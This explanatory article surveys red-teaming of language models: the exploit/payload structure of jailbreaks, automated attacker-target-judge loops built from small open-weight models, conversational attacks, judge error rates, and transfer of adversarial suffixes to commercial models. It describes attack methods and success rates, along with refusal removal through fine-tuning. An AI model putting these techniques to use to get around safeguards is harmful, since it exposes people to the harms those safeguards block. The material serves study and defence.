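# Probing AI safeguards with small open models and cataloguing harmful queries

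## What safeguards, jailbreaks and open-weight models are

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models as chat assistants. The same knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a hacker, so developers add safeguards, meaning anything that stops an AI system from helping with harm. Safeguards fail in ways that are hard to foresee, so developers and outside researchers practise red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes this as a structured search for a system's risks, which people, AI models or both can carry out. Much of the work uses small models that anyone can download. It usually produces a catalogue,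 which is a labelled collection of the prompts that got past the safeguards and of the harmful requests that people make.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first round of training, a model only continues text. If given a question about poisons, it adds whatever plausibly comes next, which may well be an answer. Developers later train it to refuse, using a smaller set of examples and people's judgments of its replies.

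*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this at Anthropic. Paid workers talked to an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies. A training procedure called reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its replies would score higher. Refusing a harmful request scores higher than answering it, so refusals become more likely. The preference model also had to reward helpfulness, because a model can avoid harm by refusing every request. A milder form of this failure, called over-refusal, is turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

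Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse, not a stored list of forbidden topics, and the tendency is most reliable for requests that resemble the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. Developers try to widen the coverage with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Nearly all leading models now go through this process, but it requires specific examples of failure, which somebody has to find first.

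An input filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Filters use extra computing power and have weaknesses, but they are quicker to update than refusals trained into the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest attacks, whereas a small classifier can be retrained every week. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Developers layer these measures, a principle called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and the next slice covers some of them.

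### Jailbreaks, exploits and payloads

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks have two parts, which Piet and colleagues call the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the reusable text that weakens the safeguard, and the payload is the harmful request placed inside that text.

A harmless example shows the difference between an exploit and a payload. Suppose a bookshop's assistant must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The customer then writes a page of stage directions casting the assistant as a character who has read every book and keeps no secrets, and repeats the question at the end. If the assistant now names the murderer, the stage directions are the exploit and the question is the payload. The customer can reuse the same stage directions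 for a different novel by changing only the question.

Piet and colleagues write such a prompt as *x* = *e* ∥ *p*, the text of the exploit *e* followed by the text of the payload *p*. Reusable exploits matter because someone with *m* exploits and *n* payloads can assemble *m* × *n* prompts, so 50 exploits and 200 payloads give 10,000 prompts. An exploit that works with almost any payload is called a universal jailbreak. A single-purpose jailbreak takes as much effort to create but works for only one request, which is why Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation have been universal.

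*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It separates the attacker's goal from the techniques used to pursue it, and treats the wrapping as a combination of parts, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or a re-encoding of the text. This division doesn't fit every attack. An attacker can also split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, so that there is no wrapping to remove and no single message contains the harmful request.

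A plain harmful query asks for something harmful without trying to get around a model's safeguards, whereas a jailbreak adds a technique for getting around them. Catalogues contain both, and their labels need to distinguish them because a failure on one means something different from a failure on the other. If a model answers the plain query, its safeguards have a gap that anyone can exploit without a jailbreak. If it refuses the plain query but answers the same query inside a jailbreak, it can evidently detect the harm, and the jailbreak caused the failure. A tester who runs only the jailbreak version cannot tell these cases apart.

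How often jailbreaks still succeed depends heavily on which developer's model is attacked. Timm and colleagues, who work with the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested leading models in July 2026 on requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the attempts in at least one of these fields. They found many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They advise developers to use, among other measures, input and output filters that work independently of the model. The team left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to what the target model does, so finding no universal jailbreaks shows resistance to common, ready-made techniques but does not necessarily show resistance to adaptive attackers, who are harder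 to stop.

### Why testers use small open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. The term is narrower than "open source" because most of these developers don't release their training data or training code. A release can't be fully undone, because removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

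A model's size is its number of parameters. The small models in this field mostly have a few billion, and one with eight billion runs on a single good graphics card. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more and need a rack of specialised hardware. A search for attacks may take many thousands of trial prompts, so the amount of computation each one needs matters. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, a 2026 study of automated attacks in Turkish and English, used the lower-parameter versions of its models to keep hardware needs to a minimum.

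Researchers also have reasons besides money to use open-weight models. Companies that host models monitor them for misuse, and a researcher who sends thousands of attacks looks much like a criminal doing the same, so the company may close the researcher's account. Bengio and colleagues note that this kind of enforcement can hinder useful safety research. Researchers who run a model on their own machine don't face this risk. They can also see everything inside the model, while a hosted model usually returns only text. This lets them measure how each change to a prompt shifts the model's internal computation towards or away from a refusal.

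Further training can undo the refusal training in an open-weight model. This gives testers, and also criminals, an attacker model that will write hostile prompts without refusing. Developers have published little about preventing this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the documentation of open-weight models and found no mention of training methods designed to resist tampering.

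Small open models are convenient to study, but attacking them is a less realistic test than attacking a commercial assistant. Someone who downloads a model gets the parameters and whatever refusal training shaped them, but not the filters and account monitoring that surround a commercial assistant. Attacks on the bare model therefore test only one of several layers of defence. It is also an open question in each case whether an attack that works on the small model will transfer, or carry over, to a large one.

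### Three jobs for a small model

A small model can serve three roles in red-teaming. As the attacker model, it writes the attack prompts. As the source model, it stands in for a larger target model, and testers find an attack on it before trying that attack on the target. As the judge, it classifies responses as harmful or not. A similar classifier placed in front of a deployed model is called an input filter.

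One small model can serve as attacker, target and judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to write attacks. A much larger model first wrote examples of each harmful goal and criteria for success. Qwen3-8B then wrote an attack, a target model replied, and a judge scored the reply against the criteria. The attacker received a low reward for garbled output, slightly more for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high reward for one that worked. In some runs, Qwen3-8B was also the target and the judge. This saves compute, but the attacker also learns from the judge's mistakes. The team sensibly used other judges for the final scoring: a larger model for familiar goals and purpose-built detectors for new ones. They started from an ordinary safety-trained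 model, so removing refusals makes an attacker model easier to obtain but isn't required.

Attacker models don't have to be small. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that learned by playing against OpenAI's GPT-5 models at large scale. It succeeded far more often than human red-teamers on a test of hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. People without the budget for this still use small models.

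### Origins in 2022

The two parts of current practice, automated attacks and a shared catalogue of harmful queries, go back to papers from 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) used one language model to attack another. The team, mostly at DeepMind, had a model generate half a million questions one might ask a stranger, more than any human tester could have written. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered each question, and a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters judged whether the answer was offensive. The attack success rate, here the share of questions that drew an offensive reply on the first try, was 3.7%, or 18,444 replies.

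Rewarding the attacker model for success raised its success rate above 40% but made its questions much less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked so well. The result that matters most for small-model probing is in an appendix. Without this reward, an attacker with 7 billion parameters succeeded 4.3% of the time, about as often as the main attacker, which had 280 billion, like its target. The smaller model's questions were also more varied.

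These numbers come from a target that was easy by present standards. The chatbot had a written instruction to behave well but no refusal training, and the fault being tested for was rudeness. Only about 2% of the original questions were themselves offensive, so most of the successes were neither jailbreaks nor harmful queries in the sense used here. The loop of attacker, target and judge lasted, and a year later *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) rebuilt it from smaller, publicly available models.

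In September 2022, Ganguli and colleagues used people instead of a model as the attacker. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on assistants of three sizes and four kinds, and the team published the whole set except for some possible personal data. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The collection also had faults that later catalogues share. Roughly 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Reviewers who rated a sample for success agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which leaves real doubt about which attacks had succeeded. The published data also contained no examples of one type of attack the team knew to be successful, asking the model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that others could use the set to train a more harmful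 model, but released it because they judged that the benefit to research outweighed this risk. Within months, hobbyists were trading jailbreaks on public websites such as JailbreakChat.

The work has since settled into a cycle. Testers probe a model, by hand or with an attacker model, and record what they find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual entries as the prompt, the response, the category of harm, a risk level and the tester's reasons for choosing that level. Testers share the record with the developer, other researchers or the public. Developers then replay the recorded attacks to test each new model, and they train models and filters on the same records to stop those attacks from working. Testers then have to look for new attacks that work on the retrained model.

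## How small models find and score attacks at scale

A loop of attacker model, target model and judge can run thousands of times overnight and produce a long list of successful attacks, but the list needs checking. Some entries will be near-copies of others, and some won't be successes because the target's answer was useless or the judge made a mistake.

### The loop, step by step

A run starts from a harmful behaviour, a short description of something the target should not help with. Many testers take theirs from HarmBench, a public benchmark that lists 200 of them. The attacker model writes a prompt for the behaviour, the target answers, and the judge compares the answer with the original behaviour. The judge should not compare the answer with the attacker's prompt, because an attacker that keeps softening a request will eventually ask something any model would answer, and that answer is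 no evidence of a weak safeguard.

In PAIR, an early method that later studies often use for comparison, the attacker rewrites the same prompt after each failed attempt. Other systems retrain the attacker on batches of scored attempts. When an attempt succeeds, the system stores the prompt with its score and moves on to the next behaviour.

Revising prompts matters less than one might expect. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead generates them in large numbers. Its attacker, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, writes 1,000 prompts at once for each behaviour. Two eight-billion-parameter models substitute for the real target, and each answers every prompt five times. A judge scores the ten answers, and only the 30 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour go to the real target. Across all 200 HarmBench behaviours, the small models produce two million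 answers and the commercial model, whose owner charges for each answer, produces at most 6,000.

At least one of the 30 prompts worked for 99.5% of the behaviours on OpenAI's GPT-4o and for 96.0% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When every method could call the attacker model equally often, Hu and colleagues' method succeeded on 92.0% of behaviours with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28.0% for PAIR and 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, another method that refines its attacks. Both targets were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. On OpenAI's newer GPT-5, the success rate was only 23% at the low reasoning setting and zero at the medium one, where most prompts returned an error message instead of an answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked those prompts.

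### Starting from a policy instead of a list

Hu and colleagues argue that a fixed list of examples like HarmBench can't cover every harm. They add that a developer can train a model on the list, so better refusals may show only that the model has memorised it. They suggest starting from a written policy, a paragraph that defines a whole category of harm such as privacy violations or defamation. The attacker then decides what to ask within that category. To cover a new risk, a tester writes one new paragraph instead of collecting new examples.

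Hu and colleagues tried this with the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, using Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters as the target. The attacker wrote 20,000 prompts per category, and a prompt counted as a success only if all five of the target's answers broke the policy. On average, 21.1% of prompts succeeded, and the rate exceeded 10% in nine of the 14 categories. They then trained the attacker on pairs of its own successful and unsuccessful prompts, which raised the average to 56.2% and the number of categories above 10% to 13.

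The policy approach is broader, but its results are harder to compare. Attackers working from HarmBench all face the same 200 requests, whereas those working from a policy write their own, so one can score higher simply by asking for milder things that still fall under the category's wording. Hu and colleagues control for some of this by fixing the number of prompts, removing near-duplicates, counting how many topics the successes cover, and measuring how closely the prompts resemble what real users type. None of these steps measures how serious the harm is. A fixed list is therefore better for comparing models, though a policy suits a search for unknown weaknesses.

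### A memory of past attacks

A simple loop does not carry information from one behaviour to the next. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a three-part memory. The first part stores earlier test cases with the attacks the system chose for them. The second tracks how often each attack worked, how many model calls it needed and how often the system has used it. The third is short-term and records what the system has already tried on the current case.

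When a new case arrives, the system finds similar past cases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie closer together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then reads their records and picks an attack, weighing attacks that have worked well against ones the system has rarely tried. The system can apply several attacks to the same prompt in turn, and its memory records which sequences work. A relevance check replaces any prompt that strays too far from the original risk.

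The memory refers to a library of attacks, which also grows. The library began with four human-designed attacks. A second part of the system searches recent research papers for new methods, writes code for the promising ones and tries them on a sample of HarmBench, reworking any that succeed less than 30% of the time. This process added eight attacks. Against Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the system succeeded on 75% of behaviours with only the human-designed attacks, 78% with only its own additions and 82% with both. The additions help, but many of their successes overlap with those of the original four.

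PAIR reached 60% on the same target. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28%, while the other search methods reached at most 5% and a fixed jailbreak by a human expert reached 14%. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 76% and AutoRedTeamer 69%, but AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 model calls to develop its attacks, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the memory.

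### Why attackers settle on a few styles

Perez and colleagues observed in 2022 that an attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat them. Tava (2026) measured this effect with open-weight models in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, and a judge scored each attack 1 for success or 0 for failure. The target also learned, through training, to refuse attacks that had worked.

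Tava turned the attacks into embeddings and averaged the distances between attacks on the same behaviour. After 24 updates, this average had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs. Over the same updates, the attacker's first attack went from succeeding on at most 4% of test behaviours to succeeding on between 58% and 85%, measured against the original version of the target. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

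The likely cause is the way the attacker earns credit. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attack with the other 15 on the same behaviour. If *r* is the attack's mark, its credit is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average of the 16 marks and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose four of the 16 attacks succeed. Then *m* is 0.25, each success earns about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the wording of the successes more likely and the wording of the failures less likely. Four copies of one trick earn exactly as much as four different tricks. A style that works slightly more often than the rest collects more credit, so the attacker uses it more, and it supplies a still larger share of the next batch of successes.

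In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested the rival explanation that attacks become less varied because the target learns to block most styles, leaving the attacker only a few. If so, attacks on a target that never learns should stay varied, but they narrowed sooner. After 12 updates they kept 50% of their original spread, compared with 89% for attacks on a learning target. After 24 updates both figures were slightly above half. In the last four updates with a learning target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in that run, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. This ten-point advantage was enough to displace approaches that still worked about half the time, which a developer would also want to know about. Tava ran each condition only once and never altered the reward, so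 the evidence that the reward caused the narrowing is good but indirect.

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward to favour variety at two levels. The attacker is a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. At the first level, a judge labels the strategies in each attack, and an attack gets a larger bonus if the others in its group rarely use the same ones. For an attack with a single strategy, the bonus before scaling is the negative logarithm of that strategy's share. If 14 of 16 successful attacks use fiction and two use translation, each fiction attack gets 0.13 and each translation attack gets 2.08.

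The second level concerns wording, which a simple distance between embeddings measures poorly because embeddings mostly reflect the topic. Song and colleagues found that two attacks on the same request had an average similarity of 0.72 if they used the same strategy and 0.65 if they used different ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Attacks that shared a strategy but made different requests averaged only 0.35. The team therefore removes the part of each embedding that identifies the request and measures the distance between what remains.

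An attack must pass an effectiveness threshold to earn either bonus. Otherwise, the attacker could earn bonuses by producing varied nonsense. Across three newer commercial models, the trained attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best competing method.

Other teams have had more mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues penalised their attacker for resembling a stored set of earlier attacks. The attacker became slightly less successful on familiar kinds of harm and more successful on new ones, but training collapsed under some settings, and they could not explain why. Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the attacker's training examples without changing the reward. In their strongest version, the average success rate fell from 56.2% to 52.5%, while the number of topics per category rose from about 182 to 346. That small drop in success is acceptable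 if the aim is to find out what a model's safeguards miss.

### Single messages and conversations

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) compares single-message and conversational attacks on eight open-weight models. For the single-message test, the team sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, the team wrote 96 malicious goals and used an attacker model to pursue them with five strategies, such as slow escalation, role-play and splitting a task into pieces. The attacker adapted each message to the target's last reply, and a typical conversation ran for five to ten turns.

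| Model | Single-message success | Conversation success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The average attack success rate was 13.1% for single messages and 64.2% for conversations. Chang and colleagues report a twofold to tenfold increase, though their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. Every model was more vulnerable in conversation, most of them by a substantial margin.

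It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from conversation itself, because the two tests used different prompts, and one counted messages while the other counted whole conversations, in which the attacker had several chances to succeed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both wrote the conversational attacks and scored them. The number of conversations is also unclear, since Chang and colleagues give it as 499 "across all models". If that is the total, each model had about 62 conversations, far fewer than the 480 combinations of goal and strategy. Cisco also sells the kind of protection the study recommends. The results are decent evidence that a single-message test misses a lot, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

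### One try or a hundred

The Cisco comparison depends on what counts as one attempt, and so does any attack success rate. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate over *k* tries is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *k* attempts works. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the second rate is

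1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model refuses 99 out of 100 attacks, the chance that it refuses 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who makes 100 tries therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In Tava's first study, the trained attackers at the last checkpoint succeeded with their first attack on 58% to 81% of test behaviours, and with at least one of eight attacks on every behaviour.

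That calculation assumes that every request is equally easy. Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the other nine have none. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries at each, the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of the requests. Extrapolating from the average alone will usually predict too many successes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped or lopsided. A tester can estimate the curve from a modest number of tries and use it to predict the success rate over many more.

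Some users of these numbers care more about whether an attack works reliably than whether it works once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts success in at least one try with success in every try. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. Hu and colleagues used both kinds of rule. A prompt had to work five times out of five in their policy test, but only one of 30 selected prompts had to work for their 99.5% result on GPT-4o. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can even change which attack looks best, as it did for two attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

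### Compliance without useful content

Researchers call a jailbreak empty when the model complies but gives nothing useful. Early studies often missed this problem because they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared such scoring methods with human judgment and found that the methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. One reason they found is that jailbreaks that get around a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. Their judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is.

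The older method of scoring attacks, checking answers for refusal phrases, is unreliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test that sent the same harmful requests many times, unchanged. The refusal-phrase check put the success rate at 100%, a model that graded the answers put it at 50%, and an informal reading by people put it at about 42%. Even the lowest figure is uncomfortable, because the test used no jailbreak.

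*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer is on topic and complete, as it would be for a harmless question. Its judge first splits the answer into pieces and selects those that bear on the original request. It then checks the selection for relevance and padding, revises it, and repeats this until the selection stops improving. This removes the disclaimers, stage directions and other clutter that a jailbreak adds to an answer and that can mislead a judge. The verdict is based only on the remaining pieces.

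To test it, Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini in which the model had not refused, and labelled them by hand. Only 73 were real successes. A check for refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successes, about four and a half times the true number. Accuracy is also misleading on this set, because most of the answers were failures. One existing judge, which relied on Llama Guard, recognised none of the 73 successes and was still 77.9% accurate. Precision (the share of flagged answers that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge flags) are more informative. Huang and colleagues report 93.2% precision and 94.5% recall for JailMeter, and only 25.7% recall for StrongREJECT.

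That verdict on StrongREJECT may be unfair. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judging methods on the same 330 answers and found StrongREJECT 93.0% accurate, second only to JADES and ahead of JailMeter. Huang and colleagues had run StrongREJECT on GPT-4o mini, while Mu ran it on a Qwen model without refusal training so that it would not refuse to process harmful text. A method that scores well with one model may not score well with another. JailMeter's standard is also questionable for dangerous subjects, because an incomplete answer might still help someone.

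If an attack counts as successful only when it gets a useful answer, a small model can look safe simply because it is incapable. When Huang and colleagues tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, the attacks succeeded less often on some of the smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow the jailbreak. Given a complicated prompt with several steps, they produced something incoherent or off the point. The same safety training might fail in a more capable model.

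This could explain an odd result in the Cisco study. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded least often against Gemma 3 1B, by far the smallest of the eight models, and Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety. But Gemma was slightly worse than average at resisting single-message attacks, which is hard to reconcile with unusually good safety training. It may have failed to keep track of longer conversations. A tester could check by putting a harmless task of similar difficulty inside the same wrapping. If the model fails at that too, its failure to answer the harmful request is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

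### How a judge's mistakes add up

When real successes are rare, even a good judge can flag mostly false ones. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against a strong model and 50 succeed. A judge that catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 failures will flag 47 or 48 real successes and 199 false ones. Only 19% of the roughly 247 flagged attempts are real, and the measured success rate is 2.5%, about five times the true rate of 0.5%.

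If the target were a weak model and 5,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, the same judge would flag 4,750 real successes and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. Precision depends on how often the attack works, so a figure from one attack and target doesn't carry over to another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends that researchers check their judge against a sample of human-labelled answers and correct the success rate for the judge's precision. The sample needs to come from the same experiment. In the same study, a purpose-built classifier had a recall of 0.97, while three chat models used as judges ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the same answers would yield very different success rates.

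A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards. If *f* is the share of failures that the judge wrongly flags, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (recall − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.02465 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 0.5%, which is the true rate. But the answer depends on a small difference between two similar numbers. If the judge wrongly flags 2.4% of failures rather than 2%, the same measurement implies seven real successes in 10,000 attempts, where the tester thought there were 50. Against a strong model, a small mistake about the judge's error rate can affect the result more than the choice of attack does.

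Repeated tries magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If a model never gives a harmful answer and a judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies at random, then over 100 tries per request the judge will flag at least one reply for 87% of requests. A tester who counts any flagged reply as a success will report an 87% attack success rate, even though no attack succeeded. Real judges often make the same mistake on similar replies, so the errors may build up more slowly than this, but they still build up. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that appeared strongest, which samples many times and needs only one flagged reply, ranked last after a correction for the judge's precision.

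An attacker model that trains against a judge can also learn to write text that the judge scores highly but that isn't a successful attack. Tava acknowledges that the drift towards hypothetical framing might partly reflect what the classifier tends to flag, since no person checked the labels. Attackers can also fool a judge deliberately. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, researchers with access to the classifier's parameters searched for text that would change its verdict, and reversed 21 of 30 correct, confident decisions.

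The easiest remedy is to recheck the answers the judge flagged. A person can read 247 answers in a day or two, whereas reading all 10,000 would take months. A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 199 false successes to about four and keep 45 of the real ones, if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, so it is safer for a person to read at least a sample before the results go into a catalogue.

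## When an attack found on a small model works on a larger one

After removing near-copies and the judge's mistakes, a tester has a list of prompts that work on a small model. These prompts matter mainly if they also work on the larger model behind a public assistant. The share that does varies from almost none to most.

### The 2023 result that made transfer a concern

Before 2023, automatic searches for jailbreaks often failed even against the model they were run on. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open-weight models to search automatically for a string of mostly meaningless text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model more likely to answer than refuse. They searched with 25 requests on Vicuna and Guanaco models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, then tried the strings on commercial models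 with 388 other requests.

| Target model | Request alone | One string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

These are shares of the 388 requests. The last column, which people quote most often, counts a request as a success if at least one of four strings worked. PaLM-2 had even more chances to fail because its answers varied between runs and the team checked eight answers per prompt. A single string did noticeably worse on every target except Claude 2, which resisted all but about eight requests (2.1%).

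The strings worried developers because they worked on companies' models whose parameters the team had never seen. Anyone with a good graphics card could prepare an attack in private and use it on a public service. Transfer rates may also understate the danger, because they measure how often an unchanged prompt works, and an attacker who can edit the prompt will often do better. Zou and colleagues gave one author 30 seconds to reword each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

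One possible reason the attacks worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation, and researchers who study image classifiers have long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its distilled copy. Zou and colleagues therefore warned against treating the low success rates on newer models as proof of better safeguards. They proposed distilling GPT-4 and Claude into small models in the same way to test whether attacks found on those copies work better on the originals.

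### Measuring transfer between twenty models

A later study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), first examined whether transfer could be predicted, then ran a version of that test on open-weight models. It compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), describes the method in detail.

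The team applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers in all. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully helpful and harmful.

From the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the team calculated two numbers for each prompt on each model:

strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

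success = the highest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₀

Strength measures how reliably a prompt gets past the safeguards, and success measures the worst result in ten tries. If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.9, the prompt has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. A prompt that scores 0.5 every time has a strength and a success of 0.5. Repeating the prompts was worthwhile because nearly one in five scored 0 on one try and 1 on another.

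Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT, run on GPT-4o mini, to judge whether attacks succeeded. Huang and colleagues found that this setup missed about three quarters of real successes. If that holds here, the study's absolute success rates are too low. Comparisons between models would be less affected, provided the judge misses successes about equally often on each.

The other quantity is the similarity of two models. Inside a model, every prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called its representation. Two models' lists can't be compared directly, since they may differ in length and the positions in them don't correspond. The team instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, took the representations from about four fifths of the way through each model, and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Then

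similarity = neighbours that both models share / all the neighbours that either model has.

Suppose two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt. Each model also has 40 that the other lacks, so there are 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 distinct neighbours, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would share about one neighbour in 100, for a similarity of 0.005. Real pairs are far more alike, but the team rarely saw a value above 0.5.

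Using only harmless prompts keeps refusals out of the measurement. If two models' similarity on recipes and homework questions still predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between them, the link must come from how the models represent text in general.

### What the two predictors can and can't tell a tester

A jailbreak's strength on the source model and the similarity of the two models both helped predict whether it would work on the target. Angell and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well strength predicted success. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the prompts that worked from those that failed.

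The more similar the two models were, the better an attack's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs also had high values. In a February talk on the study, Angell (2026) said similarity only "loosely correlates" with transfer across all the pairs.

AUROC can be high even when the transfer rate is low. If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are strong on the source and only the strongest 100 work on the target, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although 90% of the strong prompts fail to transfer. A tester can therefore use this part of the study to decide which prompts to try first, but not to estimate how many will work.

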